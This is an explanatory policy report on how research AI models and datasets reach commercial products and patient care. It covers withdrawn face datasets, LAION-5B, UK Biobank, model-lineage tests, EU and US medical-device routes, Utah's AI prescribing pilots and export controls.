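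### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Datasets are harder to recall, because people merge them, clean them up and rename them. In 2016, Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M for academic use. It contained about ten million photographs from the web, showing some 100,000 people. DukeMTMC contained footage of more than 2,000 people, filmed in 2014 by eight cameras on Duke University's campus. Microsoft and Duke withdrew their datasets in 2019, after the artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* showed who was using them. Papers citing MS-Celeb-1M included work by staff at IBM, Alibaba and the Chinese face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

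Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite these two datasets or an older one, Labeled Faces in the Wild. Researchers used the two withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawal. Copies remained on file-sharing sites, and other groups had published derived datasets under new names. Some developers had also trained models on the non-commercial images and released them under licences that allow commercial use. A company could adopt such a model in good faith without knowing that Microsoft had withdrawn the photographs it was trained on.

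The study is firm evidence that researchers kept using the datasets after they were withdrawn. It is weaker evidence that the datasets reached products, because a paper by a company's staff shows that the company experimented with the data, but not that it sold the result. Both datasets remain withdrawn, but models already trained on them are unaffected unless a regulator orders their deletion.

### A non-profit dataset behind a commercial image generator

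LAION-5B is a clear case of a research dataset being used commercially. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, published the dataset in March 2022. It contains 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Stability AI, a London company that had supported LAION with computing power, used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator released that August. LAION recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it for finished industrial products, but its licence for the links and captions allowed commercial use.

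The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while it compared images with their captions. German copyright law lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that this exception covered LAION, even though companies also used its dataset. The court counted building the dataset as research because others could gain knowledge from it, and LAION gave it away free. The Hamburg appeal court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and found that the general mining exception, which companies can also use, protected LAION as well. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

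The rulings cover the making of the dataset, not the training of Stable Diffusion. Copyright law's research exception is separate from the AI Act's exemptions, but it can similarly let a company build on a dataset that a research body collected under lenient rules. So far the courts have treated this arrangement as lawful.

In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. The cleanup did not change models already trained on the earlier version. A commercial developer would have had the same duty as LAION not to handle such images, but no AI law at the time required anyone to screen a training set before releasing it or building on it.

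### Health records and insurers

Anyone could download LAION-5B, but UK Biobank approves each project and makes the researchers sign an agreement. Its database holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers. Das reported in *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* in November 2023 that UK Biobank had opened the database several times between 2020 and 2023 to insurance-sector consultancy and technology firms that wanted to build digital tools to help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease.

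The dispute was about what UK Biobank had promised. Until February 2006 it told the public on its website that insurers would get no individual results, "nor will they be allowed access to anonymised data", according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* (2023). UK Biobank replied that it had revised this text before recruitment in 2007, and that every volunteer received information saying private firms could use anonymised data for health-related research. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies* quotes its chief executive, Rory Collins, who called it "factually wrong and damaging" to suggest that UK Biobank had not been transparent. The government sided with UK Biobank. Camrose, then a minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *UK Biobank* (2023), that the assurance given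 at recruitment concerned identifiable data and still applied.

UK Biobank has the stronger argument on consent if the recruitment papers were as it describes them, although volunteers who remembered the earlier promise had reason to feel misled. Metcalf and Sadowski, in *Asserting the public interest in health data*, raise an objection that the volunteers' consent doesn't resolve. Insurers can use the volunteers' records to discover new categories of risk, then sort other customers into those categories using data from elsewhere. Removing names from the records protects the volunteers but not these customers, who never gave consent.

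Collins had also defended the projects as health research in the public interest. Metcalf and Sadowski reply that insurers profit by avoiding the risks they find, so better prediction may make cover harder to get. They point out that UK Biobank once told the public it was "virtually impossible" to imagine approving an application from the tobacco industry, so it had been willing to consider an applicant's motives before. Their argument relies on how insurers can be expected to behave rather than on an actual customer whom one of these tools turned away. But they are right to worry about such customers, and the purpose limit that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose would protect them in a way that a promise about records can't.

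The stricter controls UK Biobank has since adopted address a different problem. In April 2026 it discovered three listings on a Chinese marketplace offering its participants' data for sale. According to its oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026), people using researchers' accounts had exported de-identified records from its online analysis platform. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It closed the platform and banned the institutions involved. In the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026), ministers promised new guidance on the control of research data. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) notes that the guidance came out in June alongside the committee's report. A staged reopening was still under way in December, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

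The committee's report also shows how little control UK Biobank had during the years of the insurance projects. From 2012, researchers could download de-identified records to their own computers if they promised to delete them when the project ended. UK Biobank did not make its own platform the normal place to work until mid-2024. The committee now wants researchers to delete old copies and wants UK Biobank to audit a sample, which the agreements already allowed. It also wants checks on everything that leaves the platform, to catch participants' records. It is unclear whether these checks would stop a trained model from reaching an insurer, because a model is a research result and researchers may take results away.

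### A method rebuilt without the weights

A developer can control a model's weights and data and still lose control of the technique, because a scientific paper is supposed to explain how the work was done. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The model predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them, which is useful for designing drugs. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website that limited what they could submit. After protests from scientists, the developers published the code in November 2024 for non-commercial use, and they give the weights to academics who apply. The terms also forbid using the model's predictions to train a similar model.

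Other groups could build similar models without the weights, because the paper's supplement set out the algorithms in detail and the main training data, a public archive of protein structures, was free. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy. Its licence allows any use, so a drug company can run it without asking Google DeepMind. The OpenFold consortium, which includes drug companies, published a preview of its own version in October 2025.

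None of this broke the licence if the teams worked from the paper and trained their own weights, because copyright protects code and text but not the method they describe. The companies did not escape any duties under the AI Act either, because a tool that helps chemists choose molecules is not normally high-risk, whoever built it. However, Google DeepMind's access rules, which may have kept some users out for safety reasons, did not apply to the reproductions.

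### What the licence audits counted

Single cases can't show how common these transfers are. Several groups have tried to measure their frequency on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and on GitHub, where programmers share code.

For *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues collected the descriptions of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They linked datasets to models through tags that the uploaders had filled in. To link models to software, they took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files containing their exact names. A program then analysed the structure of each file to check that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. That left about 136,000 repositories using 6,999 models.

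The researchers report that 35.5% of the steps from model to application (128,568 of 362,424) dropped restrictive terms. The figure counts links, so a repository that loads several models can appear several times. It also depends heavily on the rules for deciding when two licences conflict. The researchers wrote their own rules, but under those behind the EU's licensing tool, the rate falls to 3.2%.

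Most of the gap comes from licences written specially for machine learning, which account for 84.9% of the conflicts. These licences often ban certain uses and require anyone passing the model on to include the original terms. Older rules do overlook such terms. But if a repository contains only the model's name and each user downloads the weights from Hugging Face, it's debatable whether the programmer has passed the model on. A programmer who puts an open-source licence on their own code also isn't necessarily claiming that it covers the model.

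The terms of non-commercial licences survived in 20.7% of the steps from dataset to model and 6.7% of those from model to repository. Still, the common conflicts that start from a non-commercial model account for only about 12,600 links, or 3.5% of all links from models to repositories. Lawyers also disagree on whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

The same pattern appears when one model is derived from another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and compared 320,065 pairs in which one model's uploader named the other as its parent. The licence changed in 15% of the pairs, mostly towards looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement, yet uploaders who changed the licence most often chose one with no such requirement.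 The child's model card, the page that describes a model's training and limits, was also about half as long as its parent's on average. This may matter more for safety than the licence, since the missing text could include the warning that nobody had tested the model outside research.

A permissive label is not reliable evidence either. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets and models labelled with three popular licences that allow almost any use if the licence text and copyright notice stay attached. The full text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Among the fifteen most-followed organisations in the sample, only 7 of 462 items had both the text and a notice. The researchers call this "permissive-washing", but the omissions may be accidental, since Hugging Face asks uploaders to pick a licence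 from a list, while GitHub users are accustomed to adding a licence file. An uploader who forgets the file usually still meant to give permission.

None of these studies measured breaches of safety law. A homework project that loads a non-commercial model and puts an open licence on the code counts as a conflict, although it endangers nobody. Many of the applications are probably like this. When the 2026 audit removed GitHub projects that no other user had starred, the number of applications fell from 167,959 to 66,819, and even a starred project may not be a product. The figures also exclude commercial software with private code. The audits show that terms and records get lost easily in public, but they don't establish how often research-only models end up in paid products.

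### Testing descent when records are missing

An investigator who suspects that a product contains a research model should start with its developer's documentation. The model card or the configuration files that come with the weights may name the parent model. The investigator can then trace each named parent to its own parent and draw a lineage graph, a family tree of models. The tree usually has gaps. In the 2026 audit, 29.6% of models on Hugging Face named a base model and only 7.1% named any training data. Nobody checks the entries, so a named parent can also be wrong.

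Statistical tests can fill some of the gaps. The most rigorous one needs both sets of weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, start from the fact that a model's internal units have no natural order. Developers begin training with random numbers, so unit 5 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 5 in another. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but leaves each in its place. The simplest version of the test works as follows:

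1. Measure how similar the two models are, comparing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and measure again, say 999 times.
3. See where the original order ranks. If the models are independent, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

The investigator therefore chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, and that rate holds regardless of the data the developers used. The researchers also found a faster version that doesn't need the repeated shuffling. The tests still identified Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2 after its developers trained it on another 750 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

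Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test that first matches units that respond alike across the two models. It separated related from unrelated models in their trials, even when the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch, but it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee.

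In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) offer a quicker check for models on Hugging Face. Their program downloads at most a few hundred megabytes of a model's weights, instead of the usual 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. It can also estimate the proportions in a merge, a model made by averaging several others. They built it after a series of disputes that outsiders had to investigate by hand. In July 2025, for example, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying.

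Commercial products seldom come with their weights, so an investigator may only be able to query them. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's answers agree with those of a possible parent more often than chance would explain. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes. They give the suspect model 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent gets wrong in a consistent way and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5 gave its parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so for 10.

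Those tests check whether two models are related, but they don't show which one descends from the other. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to identify the parent. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it was trained on, and its descendants inherit the increase. If model B assigns an unusually high probability to model A's fine-tuning examples, but A doesn't do the same for B's, A probably came first.

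| Test | What the investigator needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | Right parent for 13 of 13 models, no false match in 107 unrelated pairs |
| *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* | Answers from the suspect | 80–90% of related models found, 90–95% of its matches correct |
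| Zhang and colleagues | The parent's internal scores and the suspect's answers | 87.8% of related pairs found, with false alarms for 1% of unrelated ones |
| *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* | The probabilities each model gives to chosen texts | Right parent 74% of the time, using the actual fine-tuning examples |

The rows are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the 2025 provenance test on their benchmark, it found only 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Much of the drop came from the format of the questions. The team had given plain text to some of the parent models and chat messages to many of the suspects, and the 2025 test was sensitive to the difference. When every model received plain text, that test ranked pairs slightly better overall than the team's own method, though the team's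 method still found more related pairs at low false-alarm rates. An investigator who can't control how a product formats its users' questions should expect results nearer the low end.

Small samples are another weakness. Zero false matches in 107 pairs is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and even a 1% rate is a problem in a broad search. If a regulator screened 1,000 chatbots and ten of them descended from a research-only model, a test with a 1% false-match rate and the detection rate Zhang and colleagues report would flag about nine of the ten, along with about ten unrelated chatbots. The researchers warn against using the test as the sole basis for enforcement, and they didn't try it against a developer who knows the questions and trains the model to answer differently. A match is a good reason to demand the weights or the training records, and an investigator who gets the weights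 can run the stronger test.

A negative result on Zhu and colleagues' test does not rule out that a product was built using research-only models or data. The test treats two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's answers or both learned from the same data. It could identify a product built on the leaked LLaMA weights. But it would not show that a face recognition system had been trained from scratch on MS-Celeb-1M or an insurer's model on UK Biobank records, and it would find no link between a drug company's copy of Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3. In those cases the investigator has to rely on records from the time, such as papers by the company's staff, download logs and data access applications.

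## Moving medical AI from study to patient care

Medical AI is easier to trace out of research than most other AI, because testing a product on patients normally requires permission, which creates dated records. But each permission covers only one stage, and some end without any authority being told.

Suppose a teaching hospital in the EU trains a model that uses vital signs, blood results and notes to warn nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital in the United States builds the same model. Software meant to detect a disease is generally a medical device in both places, under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the law that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Each hospital takes its model through four stages.

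| Stage | Permission in the EU | Permission in the US | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study on old records | Development-phase exemption in the AI Act, plus data protection law | Review by an ethics board, plus privacy law | Connecting the model to live patients |
| Silent trial on live patients, scores hidden | Disputed | Exemption for diagnostics that nobody relies on, plus an ethics board | Somebody acts on a score |
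| Clinical investigation, scores visible | Clinical investigation under the MDR | Investigational device exemption | The study closes, or somebody promotes the product |
| Routine care | CE mark, or the exemption for a hospital's own devices | FDA authorisation, or an exclusion from device law | For the exemption and the exclusion, a new user or a new function |

### Old records and hidden scores

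In a retrospective study, researchers run the model on past patients' records and compare its warnings with what happened. Article 2(8) exempts this stage from the AI Act. Ethics committees and data protection authorities oversee how the researchers use the records, but pay little attention to where the finished model goes. If the team publishes the weights or lends them to another hospital, it may not have to tell anyone.

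Tests on old records can also make a model look better than it is. A blood result may show the time the nurse took the sample, even though the ward did not see the result until an hour later. The model then seems to warn earlier than it could in practice. A silent trial reveals such problems because the model scores patients as their data arrives, while staff treat them without seeing the scores.

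In the EU, the AI Act probably covers a silent trial if Meszaros and colleagues are right to judge real-world testing by a system's intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member states' representatives, has issued joint guidance on the MDR and the AI Act, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). The guidance treats a clinical investigation of a high-risk medical device as real-world testing, but it is not binding and does not mention silent trials.

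The hospital therefore has to decide whether its silent trial is a clinical investigation. The MDR defines one as a systematic investigation that involves human subjects and assesses a device's safety or performance. It defines a subject as somebody who participates in a clinical investigation, which is circular. A silent trial systematically assesses performance on real patients, so the broader reading, which counts those patients as subjects, seems better. The hospital could reply that nobody "participates" when software reads a record that the nurses would have kept anyway.

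How a silent trial is classified may determine whether every patient has to consent. A study limited to patients well enough to sign a consent form would miss many of the sickest. In emergencies the MDR lets investigators ask for consent afterwards, but only if taking part could directly benefit the patient, and a score that clinicians never see cannot do that. The AI Act's testing procedure, in Article 60, has no emergency exception for patients. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to classify a silent trial as data research, and authorities are unlikely to find out unless somebody complains.

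The American rules are less strict. The FDA exempts studies of non-invasive diagnostic devices from most of its investigational rules if doctors don't rely on the result without confirming it by an established method. A score hidden from doctors meets that condition. An ethics board still reviews the study, but since January 2024 it has been able to waive consent if the risk to patients is minimal.

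In either place, a researcher can end the silent stage by phoning the ward about a very high score, because the model has then been used in a patient's care. The call may save a life, and a good protocol specifies who may make it and who records it. Without such a protocol, the hospital may start relying on the model while its paperwork still describes a silent trial.

### When doctors can see the alert

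In a clinical investigation, staff see the warnings and may act on them. An EU hospital or company sponsoring an investigation needs an ethics review and must apply to the national authority. For non-invasive devices below the highest risk class, the study can usually start once the authority has accepted the application as complete, unless the ethics committee objects or national law requires more. The device carries no CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU safety law. The sponsor must file a report within a year of the study's end, even if the device failed.

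The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, made the sponsor's position less clear by opening Article 60 to medical devices. In *EU Guidance Details How Technical And Clinical Standards Converge* (2025), the law firm Osborne Clarke had read the joint guidance as letting manufacturers run studies under device law without taking on all the AI Act's duties. When the Commission proposed the amendment, the law firm DLA Piper described the change to Article 60 as a way for device makers to gather real-world evidence before sale.

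Testing under Article 60 remains "without prejudice" to device law, so it can't replace the MDR's procedure. It is less clear whether a sponsor with an approved clinical investigation must also send an Article 60 testing plan to the market surveillance authority. The joint guidance predates the change and doesn't resolve this. A cautious sponsor would ask both authorities before enrolling anyone.

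In the United States, the investigational device exemption lets a sponsor supply an unauthorised device for a study. If the device poses a significant risk, the sponsor applies to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Studies of other devices need only an ethics board's approval, and the FDA may never learn of them. The sponsor judges the risk first, and the board can disagree. A sepsis alert that falsely reassures a nurse could delay urgent treatment, so its risk is hard to call insignificant.

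Under the exemption, the sponsor may not advertise or test-market the device, claim that it is safe or effective for the use under study, charge more than its costs or unduly prolong the investigation. These rules make an early commercial launch fairly easy to spot, because advertisements are public. They are less useful if the nurses like the alert and the hospital leaves it running after the last patient has enrolled. The rule against prolonging a study may cover this, but if the agency never received an application, it has no end date to check.

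### A hospital's own device in the EU

A company that wants to sell the alert in the EU will normally need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on the market. Software whose mistakes could seriously harm a patient belongs in one of the higher risk classes, probably class IIb for a sepsis alert. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that the usual sampling rules apply to AI, so the notified body can examine one representative device from each group of similar class IIb devices. It might therefore issue the certificate before anyone there has opened the alert's own technical file.

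A hospital that built the alert for itself can avoid the notified body altogether. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses internally from most of the regulation. The general safety and performance requirements still apply, and the hospital must meet several conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under a suitable quality management system.
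- It justifies in writing why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs well enough.
- It documents the design and performance, and publishes a declaration that identifies the device.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.
- It does not manufacture on an industrial scale.

The exemption also removes most of the AI Act's duties. A medical device is normally high-risk under the Act only if device law requires a notified body to assess it, so the joint guidance lists in-house devices as not high-risk on this ground. Two hospitals could therefore use identical sepsis models, one bought and one built in-house, and the Act's high-risk duties would apply only to the bought one.

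The Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. If the emergency department uses the hospital's home-made alert to decide whom doctors see first, the alert is probably high-risk despite the in-house exemption. The duties for high-risk systems would then apply from December 2027, eight months earlier than for medical devices generally.

The in-house exemption can end in ways that outsiders seldom see. If the hospital gives the model to a clinic that is a separate legal entity, the model needs assessment by a notified body and also loses its protection under the AI Act. A hospital merger or a spin-off company can have the same effect. The exemption can also end when another company starts selling an equivalent product that meets the patients' needs, because the hospital's written justification then no longer holds. Authorities can request the hospital's file only if they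 have a reason.

### What the amendment left in place for device makers

Manufacturers had wanted the AI Act to apply to medical devices only through device law. MedTech Europe, an industry body, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany and that medical devices had not. Devices instead got a delay until August 2028 and a way to remove duplicate duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which requirements can be limited because device law already protects people equally well. Arnold & Porter's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) calls the outcome a partial compromise.

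Much depends on which requirements the Commission treats as duplicates. Device law and the AI Act both require good data, but the AI Act requires more detail about where the data came from. According to the joint guidance, good governance of personal data includes being open about why it was originally collected. That duty would reveal that a commercial alert was trained on records gathered for an academic study. The amendment forbids any limit that reduces the Act's overall protection, which is a good reason to keep this duty. The question is not settled, because a further proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

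Arnold & Porter suggested that the amendment's narrower definition of a safety component might help some software-based diagnostics. The change should make little difference to a sepsis alert sold on its own, because the Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is itself a device that a notified body must assess.

### American routes around FDA review

The FDA authorised the first AI sepsis alert for sale in April 2024. Some products may not need authorisation, because Congress excluded some decision-support software from device law in 2016. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision, let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, and not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.

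In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA interprets this exclusion more broadly than it did in 2022. For example, it generally won't enforce device rules merely because software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Urgent alerts still fit the exclusion poorly, because a nurse with minutes to act can't study the basis for the model's output.

A small change in how the sepsis model's score is displayed could alter the model's legal status. A page in the patient's chart that lists risk factors and explains how they affect the next day's care might qualify for the exclusion. If the hospital's IT department later connects the same score to nurses' pagers, it probably no longer qualifies. The developer never has to register its claim to the exclusion, so nothing alerts the FDA when the claim stops being true.

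Laboratory tests are regulated differently. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to bring laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and performs itself, under its device requirements. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that these tests are professional services, not devices. The FDA did not appeal and withdrew the rule that September. Under the ruling, a laboratory that measures blood proteins and uses its own model to calculate a sepsis score from them has a good argument that the whole test is a service. The ruling doesn't help a company that sells sepsis software to hospitals.

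Other hospitals can send blood samples to the laboratory that runs the model. The model can then reach patients across the country without leaving the building, so the transfer test in the EU's hospital exemption seems well chosen but incomplete. US laboratories must still meet federal quality standards and check that a test measures what it should, but those standards don't require proof that acting on the model's score helps patients.

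"Research use only" labels give products another route from research to patient care. FDA rules let suppliers sell laboratory products that are still in the research phase if they carry the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The label does not protect a supplier that promotes the product for patient care. But if the supplier says nothing about patient care and a laboratory decides on its own to build the product into a patient test, the FDA has little power over either of them. The same words have no such defined legal role on software that only reads hospital charts, though they may show what its maker intended.

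### Why the study's accuracy does not transfer

Suppose the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 80% in its clinical investigation, meaning that it flagged 80% of patients who had sepsis. Its specificity was 95%, meaning that it raised no alert for 95% of those without it. In that study, at a teaching hospital, 2% of patients had sepsis. The model is then adopted by a smaller hospital, where patients are less seriously ill and 0.5% have sepsis. Each hospital runs it on 10,000 people.

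| | Teaching hospital | Smaller hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 50 |
| Cases the model flags | 160 | 40 |
| Cases it misses | 40 | 10 |
| False alerts | 490 | About 498 |
| Alerts that are correct | 25% | 7% |

As with the face recognition cameras, a lower base rate means that more of the alerts are false. Nurses answer about three false alerts for each real case at the teaching hospital, and about twelve at the smaller hospital. When about twelve of every thirteen alerts are false, nurses may reasonably start to respond more slowly, which would make the 40 real warnings somewhat less useful too.

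The smaller hospital would need a specificity of about 98.8%, at the same sensitivity, for a quarter of its alerts to be correct again. It could raise the score that triggers an alert, but the model would then normally miss more patients with sepsis. The acceptable number of false alerts for each early warning also depends on how many nurses are on duty, which the original study can't have measured for every hospital.

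The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. If the smaller hospital runs blood tests less often, or its patients have other illnesses that resemble sepsis, the model may misclassify more patients. With a specificity of 90%, it would give 995 false alerts, and only 4% of its alerts would be correct.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals were already using. The model was made by Epic, a major supplier of hospital record systems. The test covered about 38,000 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 7% of them. The model identified only a third of those cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It also separated patients with sepsis from others much less well than Epic had reported.

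A silent trial at the new hospital is the obvious remedy, but it needs many patients. Among 10,000 people at the smaller hospital, only 50 would have sepsis. If the model caught 40 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The trial would measure the false alert rate much more precisely, because that rate is based on the 9,950 patients without sepsis. It could not show whether nurses respond well to alerts, since they would never see them.

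Once the alert is live, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. A doctor who responds promptly may give antibiotics before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, which makes a successful warning look like a false alarm. The smaller hospital should therefore measure the model's accuracy before showing staff its output.

EU device law addresses part of this problem. Under the joint guidance, training and testing data must represent the intended patients, including their medical conditions and location, and the setting where staff will use the device. A company that sells the alert for "all hospitals" would have to support that claim. A hospital that builds its own alert must still meet the MDR's performance requirements, but no notified body checks that it does. In the United States, the FDA requires no evidence for software that qualifies for the decision-support exclusion.

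### DeepMind's Streams app at the Royal Free

Streams, an app for kidney patients' care, shows how a hospital can rely on the wrong permission when testing an app. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to work on Streams with the AI company DeepMind. The app warned doctors on their phones about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It used a standard NHS formula, not machine learning.

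The trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, many of whom had never had a kidney problem. The trust said it had the patients' implied consent, which doctors rely on when they share records for a patient's own treatment. Fiona Caldicott, then England's National Data Guardian, disagreed because, in her view, the trust had shared the records to test the app rather than to treat the patients.

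In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law. Patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records, and the trust had not told them enough about it. The ICO did not fine the trust or order it to stop using the app, which doctors were by then using in routine care. The trust instead signed an undertaking to assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. A later group claim on behalf of the patients failed, and the Court of Appeal upheld that result in December 2024.

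The trust broke an existing rule by testing Streams without a proper legal basis, and the consequences were mild. Streams was therefore not a research model that escaped regulation through a gap in AI law. It also matters whether a hospital calls something testing or care, because if the trust had treated the work as testing from the start, it would have had to ask whether DeepMind needed so many records and what patients should know.

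Moving Streams into routine care did not settle whether it worked. A 2019 evaluation found that staff recognised kidney injury more reliably with the app, but found no clear improvement in how many patients recovered their kidney function. Recognising an illness sooner helps patients only if doctors can then treat it more effectively.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions for acne

Utah has tried to write the move from supervised testing to independent use into an agreement. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, as Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reported. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

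1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Utah permits this through what it calls regulatory mitigation, which adjusts how existing state rules apply to one product for a limited time. This is not a research exemption, because patients pay, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the office can't grant such relief alone and has to work with the agency that regulates the field.

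The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from the AI's launch and may be extended. Nolla may not use the relief to offer services outside its approved proposal, disclaim liability for physical harm that the AI's output causes, or sell patients' data. It may publicise the pilot as long as it doesn't imply that Utah endorses the product. The sponsor of an FDA investigation would have much less freedom to advertise.

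The thresholds of 100 and 500 patients are easy to check, but they provide limited evidence of safety. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they found none in the first 500, it could still be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for most acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, though some are unsuitable during pregnancy. The same results would be poor evidence of safety for a drug that is dangerous at the wrong dose.

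A similar dispute had already arisen over Utah's first prescribing pilot, which began in January 2026 and lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI acts alone, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied a day later with the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which says that eleven of the board's fourteen members had signed the letter.

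The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that such staged designs turn human review from a continuous check into an occasional one. This fairly describes Nolla's third stage, though sampling isn't necessarily unsafe. A weekly sample can reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one that affects a particular group of patients. The sample would work better if physicians deliberately included some of the riskier cases.

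Federal law is a larger uncertainty. Utah's agreement leaves it in force and makes Nolla responsible for any other permits it needs. While a physician approves each prescription, Nolla could argue that its AI only supports a professional's decision and so qualifies for the federal exclusion, as long as it doesn't analyse photographs of the patient's skin. That argument becomes very weak after the 100th patient, when the AI issues prescriptions before any professional has looked at them. Nolla may therefore stop qualifying for the exclusion when it moves from Utah's first stage to its second. The FDA may not act on this. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the agency declined to comment when asked about the Doctronic pilot and said the issue was outside its purview.

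Utah expects companies running pilots to record when oversight loosens. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, they send the office data every quarter and should publish a report giving the pilot's current phase and the dates it moved between phases. An EU hospital that builds its own sepsis alert has no comparable duty to announce when its staff began to rely on it.

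## What export controls and dual-use research rules cover

Export controls, unlike medical-device rules, attach to the item itself, so they can still apply to a model after it moves to civilian use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, and the State Department controls military ones under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Separate rules for biology research govern which experiments the government will fund and who must review them.

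### How an exporter classifies a model

An exporter first checks whether the Commerce Department's rules cover the item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover all items in the United States, American items anywhere else, and some foreign products that contain or derive from controlled American ones. The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code whose first digit gives the field (4 is computers) and whose letter gives the kind of item (D is software, E is technology). Items that the rules cover but the list doesn't mention are called EAR99. Exporters can send these to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or barred users, or for barred uses.

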